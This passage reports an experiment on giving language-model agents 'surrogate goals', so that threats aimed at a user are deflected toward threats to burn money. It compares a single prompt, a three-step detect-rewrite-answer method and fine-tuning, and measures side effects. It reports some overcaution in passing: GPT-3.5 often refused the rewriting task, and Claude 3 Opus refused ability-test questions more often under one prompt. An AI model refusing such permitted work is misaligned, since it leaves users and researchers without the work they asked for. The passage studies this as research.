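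The researchers dealt with both problems by writing a long prompt (the instructions a model receives along with the scenario). They told the model to work only for the user, maximize expected utility, and remember that giving in is sometimes rational. They also gave examples of threats to ignore, such as a child forbidding a parent to watch television, and threats to take seriously, such as a kidnapper demanding $50,000. With this prompt, the models' responses varied enough to test.

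The prompt therefore partly determines the default behaviour in the experiment. This matters little for testing whether a method can reproduce a given pattern of responses, but it means the concession rates are weak evidence of how these models would handle threats in ordinary use.

### Measuring the match

A model may give in to a threat on one run and refuse on the next, so the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. For each scenario, they compared how often the original model gave in to the default threat with how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared each difference and averaged the squares across scenarios.

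Comparing only the overall concession rates could hide large errors. Suppose a model gives in to 90% of serious threats and 10% of trivial ones, and after the change it gives in to half of each. If serious and trivial threats are equally common, its overall rate stays at 50%, but the squared difference between the rates before and after the change is 0.16 in every scenario.

Sampling creates a problem of its own. If the true rate is 50% for both threats, the observed rates will usually differ by chance, and with 20 samples of each the squared difference will average 0.025. That would suggest a gap of about 16 percentage points where there is none. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of the part that is due to chance. If x and y are the two observed rates and n is the number of samples of each, the estimate for one scenario is

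(x − y)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1) − y(1 − y)/(n − 1).

If a model gives in 14 times out of 20 to the default threat and 11 times out of 20 to the surrogate threat, the estimated squared difference is 0.0225 − 0.0111 − 0.0130 = −0.0016. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the estimates are correct on average, and averaging over many scenarios removes much of the noise. A true average of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

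This measure treats giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, but a threatener cares which it is. In the worked example, a target that gives in to 67% of surrogate threats instead of 70% reduces the threatener's expected gain from 26.5 to 25.15. To offset this, carrying out the surrogate threat would have to reduce the threatener's payoff by less than 1.9, compared with 10 for the default threat. A model could therefore score well and still leave threateners with a reason to target the original goal. The errors would roughly cancel out if they went in both directions and threateners couldn't predict them.

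### Three ways to build the agent

The simplest method is a single prompt. The researchers explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money exactly like one spending $1,000 to harm the user, but to ignore the surrogate goal in all other situations. They included short labelled examples of surrogate threats. They left out complete sample answers because the right behaviour might be to give in a quarter of the time, which is hard to convey with a sample answer, and because the right rate differs from model to model.

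The extra instructions have to override the ordinary ones, under which the model should ignore any threat that doesn't harm the user. One example in the ordinary prompt is an agent that threatens to waste its own resources on useless actions, and burning money fits that description. This conflict may explain some of the problems with the single prompt.

The *three-step method* avoids the conflict by splitting the work between separate contexts, so that no step sees the instructions for the others:

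1. The model checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money.
2. If so, it rewrites the text so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more ordinary threat, and leaves everything else alone. In one of the examples, an author who threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher spends more on promotion becomes an author who threatens to leave, at a cost of $500,000.
3. The model answers the rewritten text using the ordinary prompt.

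At the answering step, the model must see only the rewritten text, so that it can't tell the threat is a surrogate. Otherwise it might refuse more often because burnt money can't hurt the user, or overcorrect because of the special instructions and refuse less often. This way, it responds as it would to any default threat, and nobody has to work out in advance how often it should refuse. Any difference between its responses to surrogate and default threats then has to come from mistakes in detecting or rewriting the threat.

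With fine-tuning, the model learns the responses directly. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. If the model originally gave in to a default threat 2 times out of 10, they aimed for training examples that gave in to the matching surrogate threat at the same rate. They also trained the model to keep its old responses to default threats and to refuse pointless threats.

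In one variant, they used the model's own answers to default threats as the correct answers to surrogate threats. So the model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about, say, damaging rumours. This worked surprisingly well, probably because the two threats in each scenario are so similar. It also worked better than training on answers from GPT-4, a more capable model, perhaps because the aim was for GPT-3.5 to keep behaving like itself.

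### How closely the responses matched

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between surrogate and default threats. The three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the language models.

Both of the better methods also caused no detectable change in responses to default threats. The single prompt changed these responses considerably, although it included instructions to leave them unchanged. Its effect on responses to pointless threats varied between models, while the other two methods generally did well on them.

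The three-step method's one clear failure was that GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The scenarios it did rewrite may have been the milder ones, in which case its score on them is a poor guide to the rest. In practice, an agent that refused to process nearly half of all surrogate threats would give threateners little reason to make them. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the rewriting step alone, and this version again did better than the single prompt.

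The scenarios probably make rewriting easier than in real life. David already knows that ScamCo could spread rumours and how much harm that would do, and the publisher's text mentions that the author could have left. A real threatener who means to burn money needn't mention what it would otherwise have done. The model would then have to guess, and it could give in or not depending on whether it guessed a bad review or an arson attack.

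### Side effects

The researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios, again with GPT-4's help, to test whether the methods also changed behaviour when money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them somebody plans to burn the money, usually as performance art, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. The model chooses between an action that would save the money and one with some other aim. Some scenarios are deliberately confusing, such as one with a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside.

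The chance of choosing to save the money shifted by about 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method, depending on the model. With the single prompt, it shifted by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't, which the researchers think would be unacceptable for most purposes. The shift after fine-tuning was about 9 points, but the fine-tuned models in this comparison also received the single prompt and were all versions of GPT-3.5, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

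The three-step method is in effect a dormant surrogate goal that activates when the detection step finds a surrogate threat. Otherwise, the model answers the original text as usual, so the small remaining shift should come mostly from false alarms.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Change in responses to default threats | Shift when nobody makes a threat | Scores on ability tests |
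|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Considerable | A little over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Large drop for some models |
| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Closest | None detected | About 9 points | Little or no change |
| Three steps | Close second | None detected | About 1 to 5 points | Little or no change |

The ability tests used general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks from standard benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on them with the single prompt, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 was unaffected. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how well it handled the extra instructions.

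The researchers also checked whether a surrogate goal would affect a model's other values. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell only with the single prompt, and only for a few models. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 2,200 statements associated with traits such as narcissism or a desire for power. The methods changed few or no answers, but this is weak evidence because the models often refused to respond. Only 197 statements received a valid answer from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about wanting wealth.

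Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, because it matches default responses almost as well as fine-tuning does and has fewer side effects. That seems right for models that will do the rewriting.

### What the experiment left out

The experiment had no threatener. GPT-4 and the researchers wrote every threat in advance, so the results can't show whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening to burn money. The three-step method might make the goal harder to believe in, because the model that answers doesn't have one. A threatener who inspected that model would find nothing unusual, and would have to verify that the owner was using the other two steps and wouldn't switch them off.

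The researchers built their scenarios so that the size and tone of the threat could be varied, but the published results don't use these options. It is therefore unclear how well the detector would work on veiled threats, such as a contractor remarking to a mayor that someone may burn some money to make a point. The results also don't include an estimate of the cost ratio α, which would require measuring how much money a threatener has to burn to get the same response as a given default threat.

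The model made only one decision, whether to give in or refuse. The researchers didn't test the harder cases described earlier, in which the target can fight back with its own advertisements or the threat draws in a third party.

More recent work concerns models without any such modification. In the agenda, DiGiovanni plans to test whether they recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), or fail to suggest SPIs where they would clearly help. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes tests that would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents, which would add the live opponent that the 101 scenarios lack.

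DiGiovanni's informal impression so far is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. Such a weakness would matter more for the single prompt, which requires the model to understand what a surrogate goal is, than for the three-step method, which only requires it to recognize a threat, rewrite it and answer.
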